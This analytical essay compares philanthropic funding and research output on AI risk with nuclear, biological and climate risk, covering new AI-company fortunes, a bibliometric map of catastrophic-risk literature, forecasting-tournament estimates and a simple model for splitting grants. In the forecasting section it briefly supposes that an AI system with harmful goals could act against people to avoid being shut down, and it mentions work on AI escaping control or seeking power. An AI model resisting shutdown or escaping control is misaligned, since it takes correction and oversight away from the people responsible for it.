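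Toma thought the net figure understated the damage. MacArthur had given large, multi-year grants with few restrictions, and some organisations had hardly any other major funder. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The average of $47 million ends in 2020, so it excludes both MacArthur's departure and what newer donors have given since, and any ratio between it and a 2026 figure for AI is only a rough guide. On that rough comparison, Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 alone were more than seven times a typical year of all private nuclear giving.

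Toma's account doesn't suggest that MacArthur left nuclear work to fund AI. But its exit weakened Berger's 2014 case for leaving nuclear war to other philanthropists. Donors who had moved to AI could easily have filled the expected funding gap of $5 million a year, which is about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving now plans to commit to AI annually.

A partial replacement came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million from Carnegie, Longview, two other named funders and an anonymous donor. Carnegie, a foundation that describes itself as the largest private funder of nuclear work, promised up to $4 million of this over two years. Carnegie and Longview already had nuclear programmes, so they might have given some of the $10.2 million anyway.

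The consortium received nearly 500 applications and in January 2026 awarded $5.44 million to 12 of them. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* had reported at the launch that grants would probably be at least $500,000, but nine of the twelve were smaller. Longview backed ten of the projects, and Founders Pledge, whose fund also covers several hazards, backed one. So a few donors with a general interest in catastrophes still pay for nuclear work, on a small scale.

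At the launch the consortium had also said it would look at how AI and space technology affect nuclear danger. Three of the twelve winning projects have titles about space, two on the Outer Space Treaty and one on nuclear escalation in orbit. Together they received about $1.4 million, a quarter of the round. None of the titles includes AI. The nearest is a $385,000 project at the University of Pennsylvania on competition between the United States and China and the risk from "Emerging Technologies". The one new nuclear fund that named AI as an interest therefore spent its first round without an obvious AI project. However, a project on managing crises could well have a chapter on AI that its title doesn't reflect, and the consortium may have received few good proposals on the subject.

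From 1983 to April 2025, Carnegie's nuclear programme made more than 600 grants worth just over $160 million in total. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution the same amount in a single grant. Carnegie did not adjust its total for inflation, so its early grants were worth more in today's money than the total suggests. At the average size of the January awards, $160 million would pay for about 350 nuclear projects, enough to cover most of the applications the consortium received.

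The difference in funding is larger than the difference in effort, though. The consortium mostly supports policy research, modelling and dialogue, where the main cost is staff time. AI safety groups also need computing power, and they compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more money for computing and staff. If an AI researcher costs several times as much to employ as an arms-control analyst, ten times the funding might support only two or three times as many people.

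### The choice of denominator

Climate change is the largest exception to the claim that AI receives most of the money. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. If that ratio is exact, AI safety received $450–750 million that year, roughly three to four times Coefficient Giving's own $168 million. Such a large total is hard to reconcile with the same article's description of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of AI safety funding. The total may include policy work that the $168 million leaves out, or the factor of 20 may be rough. Even a rough factor of 20 is enough to show that climate receives many times more.

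The ratio is also out of date. In 2026 Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI, so if climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, the ratio has fallen to between 9 and 15 to 1, not counting other AI donors. The climate total covers all efforts to limit climate risk, whereas the specialists in global catastrophes who study climate mostly care about extreme warming or the collapse of food supplies. A donor who pays for solar panels may not have thought about either. But cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming, so it would be wrong to leave the money out.

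Government spending makes the comparison even harder. Toma cites US nuclear spending of $63.4 billion a year, more than 1,300 times the philanthropic total. Much of it pays for the weapons and the forces that operate them. Whether to count this as spending on prevention or as adding to the danger depends on whether one believes deterrence has prevented nuclear war. Toma argues that governments pursue narrow national interests and that private donors should pay for independent checks on them.

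80,000 Hours uses a narrower count in its profile of nuclear war, and guesses that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on reducing the risk, most of it from governments. Private donors' $47 million is between 0.5% and 5% of that. MacArthur's $15 million is at most 1.5%, so its departure could cut philanthropic funding by a third but barely change total spending. This would hardly affect the outcome if philanthropists fund the same activities as governments. But if they fund criticism of nuclear policy or unofficial talks between rivals, governments will not replace the money, and the philanthropic total matters more than the overall one.

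Biology also has public support to fall back on, since governments run the health services and laboratories that detect and treat infections. Governments have also begun to pay for work on AI and biology together. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that Britain put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026. That is more than Coefficient Giving granted for biosecurity in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models instead of cash.

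Such a laboratory doesn't fit neatly into a table with one row per hazard. It could be counted under AI, biosecurity, or both, and each choice would give a different picture of how neglected the overlap is. A $3.4 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation raises the same problem. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the money will pay researchers to find out how well AI models' test scores predict what the models can do in a real biology laboratory. Totals by hazard are therefore weak evidence of whether work that connects hazards is neglected or well funded.

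Outside philanthropy, AI companies pay for safety research on their own models, and several governments fund AI safety or security institutes. A comparison that adds government money to the nuclear and health totals should also add these sums to the AI total. The published comparisons between AI and climate philanthropy leave them out.

AI's share of funding depends heavily on which causes are counted, as Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants show. AI received 84% of what the organisation committed to AI and biosecurity together. Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so AI received at most 35% of that total. If a typical year of nuclear philanthropy is added to the AI and biosecurity grants, AI's share is 76%. If climate philanthropy is added as well, the share falls to between 2% and 4%.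 The last two figures combine different years and leave out AI's other donors, but no plausible correction would bring them close together.

The right denominator depends on the question. The narrow ones show how the donors who once considered the whole list of hazards now divide their money, and by that measure the field has specialised in AI. Todd's guess about AI's share of effective altruism's resources also uses a narrow denominator. The wide ones help to show how neglected each danger is by society as a whole, and philanthropists were still giving far less to AI safety than to climate change in 2024. AI could therefore be underfunded in the world and still take too much of one small field's attention. The narrow figures matter more for judging whether researchers have stopped studying the links between hazards, because a general climate charity or a weapons programme was never likely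 to pay for that research.

### The new AI fortunes

All these totals may soon look small, because the companies that build advanced AI have made their founders, employees and affiliated charities very rich, and many of them have promised to give away much of the money.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). In March 2026 Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This includes the first instalments of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", the foundation's name for helping society withstand the harm AI might do. By August the foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion.

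Much of the early money has gone to subjects other than catastrophe. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reported $100 million for AI research on Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for studying the economic future. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reported more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The first grants for AI resilience come to more than $130 million, about a fifth of the four sums combined.

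Even that fifth covers more than AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides the programme among engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only part of the problem. In biology, he prefers defences that would work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air. The OpenAI Foundation's three priorities are life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society, and it has no separate programme for nuclear war or climate change.

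Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate pools of charitable money. The first is the company-owned Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The second consists of shares that employees have pledged, plus up to three shares from the company for each. An estimate at $95 a share put the employees' part at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion.

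The first two pools were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November, after losing about $12 billion in four days as the share price fell. The third is a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its stock-market filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders have not decided how much they will give, to whom, or when, and most of their shares may stay locked up for up to a year.

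Anthropic has only hinted at what its own fund will support. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional non-profits and payments to particular groups of people, and says the fund might address the effect of AI on jobs, for example. Most of Anthropic's research on AI safety will stay inside the company, because it also has commercial value. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the fund is not allowed to use its shares for lobbying or political gifts. Anthropic pays for its political work separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is close to what all private donors together used to spend on nuclear issues in a year.

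Employees may choose different causes from their employer. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities are preparing for donations to fight extreme poverty and to study the welfare of wild animals. Many employees have ties to effective altruism, which supports those causes as well as AI safety. The US Treasury secretary said that one co-founder will give to a government savings scheme for children. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned Pollard that giving money away well is difficult and does not happen automatically. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks AI donors may move faster than earlier tycoons, but he said few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

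Coefficient Giving is likely to influence where some of this money goes. Its founders, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, and a spokesperson has said they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Berger said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a great deal but that he did not expect it to become "overwhelmingly dominant".

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Donors may give much less than they intend. But if 1% of the $37 billion went to nuclear risk, the field would receive about eight times its yearly average for 2014 to 2020.

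## What do the publications show?

AI's lead over other risks is much smaller in published research on global catastrophes than in funding. In a typical year about a quarter of the field's publications focus on AI, whereas AI received 84% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI and biosecurity in 2025. The publication figure comes from the first systematic map of this literature, by Jehn and colleagues. They stopped collecting documents in July 2024 and searched only for the field's own terms, which most AI safety researchers no longer use, so AI's share may be modest partly because AI research has moved elsewhere.

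### How Jehn and colleagues mapped the field

On 3 July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that contain "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Hardly anyone outside the field uses the first phrase, but the second also appears in papers about a patient's illness or a struggling industry, so the researchers needed a way to sort the results.

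Jehn and colleagues compared the documents' reference lists, a method called bibliographic coupling. Suppose paper A is about an AI system that escapes control, paper B is about an arms race between AI companies, and paper C is about feeding people after a nuclear war. All three cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, and A and B also cite *Superintelligence*. In a plain count, A and B share two references and every other pair shares one. Jehn and colleagues instead divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times the whole dataset cites it, so that a few famous works would not link all the documents. In this three-paper example, Bostrom's paper adds 1/3 to the link between each pair, and *Superintelligence* adds 1/2 to the link between A and B. The link between A and B is therefore 5/6, and C's link to each of them is 1/3. Clustering software then finds groups whose members are strongly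 linked to each other and weakly linked to other documents. It would group A and B and leave out C, without using any information about their subjects.

Jehn and colleagues excluded roughly half of the 3,437 documents from the network because they overlapped too little with the rest. They also dropped very small clusters and weakly linked documents. After reading titles and abstracts, they voted to remove eight clusters unrelated to global catastrophes, and later removed three more that contained very few relevant papers. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Four are about hazards or the technologies behind them: AI, climate change, pandemics and emerging biotechnology. The others cover the field's foundations, governance, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, and how people reason about risk.

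The sorting produced some odd results. *Democratising Risk* and a well-known report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power both ended up among the unconnected documents, possibly because OpenAlex's reference lists are sometimes incomplete. Ord's *The Precipice*, a survey of every major hazard, ended up in the food security cluster. The boundaries between clusters are less reliable than the broad pattern. A referee for the paper by Jehn and colleagues noted that other researchers would be unlikely to reproduce the clusters exactly, because so much depends on judgement.

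### AI first, climate change close behind

The field's output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the hazard with the most publications, with climate change a close second. Nearly all the other clusters include some discussion of AI. The clusters' shares have stayed fairly stable since 2010. The main exceptions are a steady decline in governance's share, a burst of pandemic papers in 2020, and research on emergency food, which began in 2015.

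Jehn and colleagues also write that the field's attention to AI has intensified over time, which is hard to reconcile with stable shares. They attribute AI's lead to the interests of the field's early scholars. A referee objected that the 2008 book had only one chapter on AI, and that the focus on AI came later, as people studied the subject more. If that focus had come much later than 2010, the AI cluster's share should have risen noticeably since then. The stable shares fit better with AI already leading by about 2010, when the Future of Humanity Institute was turning towards AI.

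In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of pandemic papers rose while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers switched from other hazards to pandemics. If so, people in the field could change subject quickly when they had a reason. But most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" loosely, to mean something very bad, so many of their authors may have been newcomers to the field who happened to use the phrase.

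The two largest hazard clusters also contain much loosely related work. Only two of the climate papers are about what an existential risk from climate change would be. The AI cluster includes papers on bias in language software, whether digital minds could have moral status, and why fears of AI are exaggerated. Cluster size therefore shows how often researchers in a subject use the field's terms, which is only a rough guide to how much they study catastrophe.

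The largest overlaps in references are those of the foundations cluster with AI and with climate change. Jehn and colleagues attribute both to the early scholars' interest in AI, but that can explain only the overlap with AI. Cluster size probably explains part of both, because the published overlaps are totals, and a cluster with more papers has more references to share. Some of the overlap may also reflect little more than a common definition, since many papers cite a founding text just to say what an existential risk is.

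Climate research has the most even links to the other clusters, and Jehn and colleagues describe it as a "kind of connective tissue" between the field and wider research on risk. If AI research broke away completely, research on the remaining hazards would still have climate as a common subject.

Papers from different clusters also tend to appear in different journals. Among the most common journals, *Futures* has papers only from the foundations cluster, while *AI & Society* has papers only from the AI cluster and the cluster on reasoning about risk. No journal covers the whole field, so a researcher who follows the main journal in one subject could easily miss work on another.

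### The missing nuclear cluster

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. A few nuclear papers appear in the dataset, including a calculation that no country needs more than 100 warheads for deterrence. In the food security cluster, nuclear war is mostly a reason to study emergency food. Climate models of nuclear winter are largely absent because the scientists who build them rarely use either search term. Nuclear war is much more prominent outside the field. Jehn and colleagues cite Boyd and Wilson, who searched the United Nations digital library and found that 69% of its mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

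Jehn and colleagues think nuclear war has no cluster because its researchers formed a community decades before anyone spoke of existential risk. Their explanation can't be complete, because climate research is also old and has one of the largest clusters. They describe the climate cluster as mainly the work of the catastrophic-risk community, so that community could have produced a nuclear cluster too. It seems to have written much less about nuclear war than about climate change, at least when using its own terminology.

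The shared bibliography of Shackelford and colleagues may help explain why. They used more search terms than Jehn and colleagues, including "human extinction", "doomsday" and "collapse of civilization", and their volunteers judged whether each paper was about a global catastrophe. Of these papers, 23% were called relevant by at least one volunteer. But when two or more volunteers judged the same paper and one of them called it relevant, agreement averaged only 56%.

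Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and above average for AI, climate change and asteroids or other cosmic disasters. It was no higher than average for war and terrorism, or for ecosystem collapse. Shackelford and colleagues warned that the field might marginalise hazards that seemed less typical of it. They added that the typical hazards might be the bigger ones, and that their volunteers were not a random sample of researchers. Jehn and colleagues later found gaps in two of the subjects on which the volunteers had agreed less, nuclear war and ecosystem collapse.

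They also found no document that explicitly treats conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, a gap that matters for the links between hazards. Political scientists have written at length about this risk factor, but in other terms.

Software has not settled which papers are relevant either. Shackelford and colleagues trained a neural network on the volunteers' judgements to predict the relevance of new papers. At its most inclusive setting, it caught 96% of the relevant papers in a test, but about three-quarters of the papers it selected were irrelevant. People therefore still check the network's suggestions for the bibliography.

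### Counting AI safety papers

Timing is the simplest explanation for the gap between AI's share of publications and its share of funding. Jehn and colleagues' last full year of data is 2023, before ERA and 80,000 Hours narrowed their work to AI and before Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled. Any papers resulting from these changes would have appeared after the search.

Vocabulary probably matters more. An engineer writing about detecting deception in a language model has little reason to mention human extinction. The LessWrong post *A genealogy of AI safety* catalogues events in the subject's history and classes 67% of those from 2005 to 2013 as work on foundations and strategy. That share fell to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share of technical work rose to about 60%.

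Much AI safety research also appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who found that only a small fraction of the AI research they collected had gone through traditional academic channels. Preprints such as Carlsmith's report, which authors post before or instead of journal publication, are less of a problem because OpenAlex lists them.

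Counts of AI safety papers are far larger when they do not depend on the field's vocabulary. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a machine-learning model to find relevant articles in a very large research database. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the subject has no authoritative journal and no standard category in the main repositories, so staff had to write their own definition, which they made very broad, and test it by labelling articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with annual output roughly quadrupling over the period.

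ETO's newer figures, in *AI safety*, include 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024. These make up 21% of the total, which is therefore about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%. The earlier estimate was 2%, but part of the rise may come from improvements to the underlying data, which ETO mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

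Another LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, uses a narrower definition. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI and included work on reliability as well as safety.

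| Count | Period | AI safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | 2023 | About 40 | A quarter of catastrophic-risk documents |
| ETO, earlier data | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 2% of AI research |
| ETO, newer data | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 3% of AI research |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% of 9,439 generative AI papers |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2023 | 101 | 1.5% of papers at three conferences |
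| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2026, two conferences | 999 | 8.3% of papers |

The estimate of about 40 AI documents is a quarter of the roughly 150 documents that Jehn and colleagues found for 2023. ETO's newer total averages more than 9,000 AI safety articles a year. So the AI documents on the map of catastrophic-risk research probably amount to less than 1% of AI safety research on the broadest definition. Even on the narrow definition, three conferences accepted more than twice as many AI safety papers in 2023 as the map contains.

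If a count of research on catastrophe includes AI safety papers that never mention existential risk, it should also include the climate, pandemic and nuclear papers that never mention it. Those literatures are also very large, so the publications don't show that AI makes up nearly all research on catastrophe.

The counts are better evidence that AI safety has outgrown the field it came from. Three-quarters of the AI safety papers in the conference count come from 2025 and 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in the subject, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder but only about 5% of the total. The search misses some of these links, but the share of papers with one has fallen steeply. Geography is further evidence. Authors in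 the United States and Britain produce about 60% of catastrophic-risk publications, while American authors appear on 21% of ETO's AI safety articles and British authors on 4%.

AI's stable share of the older field's publications therefore has two possible explanations. AI may never have crowded out other subjects in the research, whatever happened to funding. Or most new AI safety researchers may have published elsewhere, in their own terms and for their own readers. The growth of the conference papers favours the second explanation, because AI safety research was expanding much faster than the AI cluster's stable share would suggest.

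Part of AI safety has since moved further from catastrophic-risk research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic and is now standard practice. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and few of the researchers who wrote them would need to know that catastrophic-risk research exists.

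### What shared references can reveal

Overlapping references are reasonable evidence that two groups of researchers read the same work, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone studies the links between hazards. The software assigns each paper to a single cluster, so a paper on how AI could worsen pandemics and nuclear tension counts as an AI paper, and one on how social collapse could interrupt geoengineering counts as a foundational text. A hundred such papers could exist without forming a separate cluster. Two papers can also share many references on AI without either mentioning another hazard.

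Asteroid and AI researchers may share few references because there is little for them to study together, so low overlap does not prove neglect. Judging whether a link is neglected also requires some idea of how much it matters, which citations can't provide. The published overlaps combine documents from every year, so they can't show whether research on AI has become more separate from research on other hazards.

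Subject labels have similar problems. Only 3 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count are labelled biological risk. But each paper gets one label, and a paper testing whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen might well be counted under dangerous-capability evaluations, which has 55 papers. Biosecurity researchers also have their own journals, and may have no reason to submit to a machine-learning conference.

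Jehn and colleagues recommend more research on hazards other than AI, but explicitly not less research on AI. They suggest regular workshops across clusters, especially between technical subjects such as AI and policy subjects such as governance. They also think AI researchers could borrow risk assessment methods from climate science. Their model for such exchange is the food security cluster, which already draws on several fields.

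Five of the nine authors work at ALLFED or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which would benefit if funders took this advice. But Open Philanthropy, whose grants favour AI, paid for the study, and the authors published their data and code, so anyone who suspects a bias can check the count. Their recommendations go further than their evidence, because they found real gaps in the literature but did not test whether AI's popularity caused the gaps or whether workshops would close them.

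A more direct test would be to count the papers that analyse two hazards together and see whether their share has changed. The bibliography of Shackelford and colleagues is a good place to start, because volunteers judged each paper's relevance to every class of risk separately. Someone would still have to read the papers marked relevant to two or more classes, since many probably just list several hazards in the introduction.

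## What is the case for specialising in AI?

People who favour specialising in AI argue that it is the largest catastrophic risk, that it could arrive soon, and that work on it began with very little money. They add that a general field of catastrophic risk would struggle to supply the technical skills and recruits the work needs. Most of these arguments hold up. They make a good case for having many AI specialists, but a weaker one for giving hazards outside AI and biology as little money as some donors now do.

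### The size of the risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century: 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards combined. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the figure for AI already assumes people will work hard on the problem. McAleese thinks the risk would be far higher without that work, in which case Ord's number understates what safety work could achieve.

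Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collected judgements from many people in a tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. They made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and then revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

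The table compares Ord's estimates with the tournament's medians. The superforecasters' and AI experts' figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear experts' figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the biology experts' figures from Williams. Each group of experts rated the hazard it specialises in, and the bottom row covers experts of all kinds.

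| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.012% | – | 1.01% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – | – |
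| Any cause | 17% | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Experts and superforecasters differed by only a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe. They differed by a factor of more than 80 on biological extinction, but only seven biology experts answered the final survey, and Williams warns that they aren't representative of their profession.

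How to divide money between hazards depends more on their relative risks than on their absolute levels. Superforecasters and experts both made extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, whereas Ord made an existential catastrophe from AI a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear war. Ord and the superforecasters thus differ widely on this ratio, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios in the same post that gives their numbers. They also disagree about which hazard comes second, since superforecasters thought nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. AI's lead on extinction is therefore fairly robust, but the size of that lead and the order of the hazards below it are not.

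A more basic objection is that separate probabilities leave out how the hazards affect one another. In the discussion below *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Ord wrote that his estimates did not include the hazards' roles as risk factors, such as how being on the brink of nuclear war affects total risk.

### Ranking by extinction and by deaths

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Their median forecasts imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear catastrophes and less than 1% of biological ones. The 2008 Oxford survey had the same pattern.

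The forecasters argued that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and that nobody would target remote places such as Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Whether the war killed people there would depend on the severity of nuclear winter, which the forecasters could not agree on. An AI system with harmful goals might go on using up the resources that survivors need, or act against them to avoid being shut down. Some forecasters doubted this, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

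A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a catastrophe that falls short of extinction kills 20% of humanity on average. The superforecasters' median estimates give AI a 1.75% chance of causing such a catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1.75% + 0.38%, or 0.73% of the world's 8 billion people, which is about 58 million. For nuclear weapons it is 0.2 × 3.93% + 0.07%, or 0.86%, which is about 69 million. If the average catastrophe kills only 10%, the expected loss from AI is slightly larger than that from nuclear weapons.

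A donor who trusts the superforecasters and counts only the deaths of people then alive therefore has no clear favourite. If the donor also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, AI is about five times as bad. The experts' median forecasts give AI 2.4 times the expected deaths and 5.5 times the extinction risk.

Ranking risks by extinction also depends on how well survivors could rebuild. One reader of Todd's post argued that the field underrates disasters that leave survivors, because a second civilisation would start with depleted resources. Ord replied that for hazards such as nuclear war he had assumed that a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. On those assumptions, collapses without recovery add as much risk as direct extinction, doubling the total. If the chance of recovery were only 50%, they would add five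 times as much risk as direct extinction, and Ord's figure for nuclear war would triple. AI would still be more than thirty times as dangerous on his numbers.

### Which forecasters to believe

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument barely changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody would soon check a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

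There are reasons to discount the experts' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage quoted below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so the sample probably has a larger share of worried people than the professions it came from. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower risks. Among AI experts in the top fifth at this, the median for extinction was 0.24% instead of 3%, though there were only five of them.

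The superforecasters did badly on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by September 2025. Four of the questions concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

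This doesn't settle who is right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-run risk. But part of the superforecasters' optimism depended on when they expected advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, although the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now expects such AI well before 2070 should therefore have moved part of the way towards the experts' estimate.

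Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but nobody had tested this.

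### How soon AI might come

The argument from urgency relies on Bostrom's distinction, which McAleese uses, between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk comes all at once, during a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligent machine. People need to survive the other hazards only until that transition, because if it goes well, a superintelligence that shares human goals could protect them from those hazards, and if it goes badly, the hazards no longer matter.

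On this view, short AI timelines reduce the risk from every hazard except AI. The superforecasters' 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.05% a year. If superintelligence arrived in ten years and ended the nuclear danger, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before then would be only about 0.5%. The chance of an AI catastrophe would be at least as high as before, so AI would go from half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe to about four times as likely.

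The weak point of the argument is its assumption that success with AI would end the other risks. AI systems could do what their owners wanted while those owners still kept missiles aimed at each other. A nuclear war or a pandemic during the transition to advanced AI could also make a good outcome less likely, so the years before that transition may be the worst time to neglect other hazards.

Short timelines also change which AI work makes sense. Todd's interviewees suggested that people might be neglecting measures for very short timelines because most people could do little if AI arrived that soon. A student who starts a doctorate today may finish too late to help. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across earlier and later dates. A donor who hedges has some reason to fund work on other hazards, because those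 hazards have more time to cause damage if AI comes late.

### Where the next dollar does most

AI risk's low funding was once a strong argument for specialising in it, since climate change and global health already had large budgets. The tournament's participants seem to have thought AI risk was still neglected in 2022. Both superforecasters and experts gave it the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. They were also asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these dangers, and the superforecasters' final answer put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought nuclear work should get more in total, but that AI work was further short of what it should get.

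Funding has changed a lot since then. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it could usually offer outside donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones Good Ventures was funding. One reason was that some policy groups work better with money from donors who share their politics or nationality. It also argued that AI progress had created more good projects and more qualified people, which would make each dollar more useful. But the organisation was asking for money, and its AI commitments have roughly tripled since. It is hard to tell from outside whether the new projects have kept up with the new money.

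A simple model relates the best split of money between AI and other hazards to how productive each area is. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of an area's budget removes the same amount of risk, whether the budget goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. If a donor spends x on AI and y on other hazards, the benefit is a ln x + b ln y, where a and b measure how productive each area is. One more dollar adds a/x to the benefit if spent on AI and b/y if spent elsewhere. If these differ, the donor can do better by moving money to the area with the larger figure, so at the best split they are equal and x/y = a/b. If AI is four times as productive, a fund with $10 million should give $8 million to AI and $2 million to the rest.

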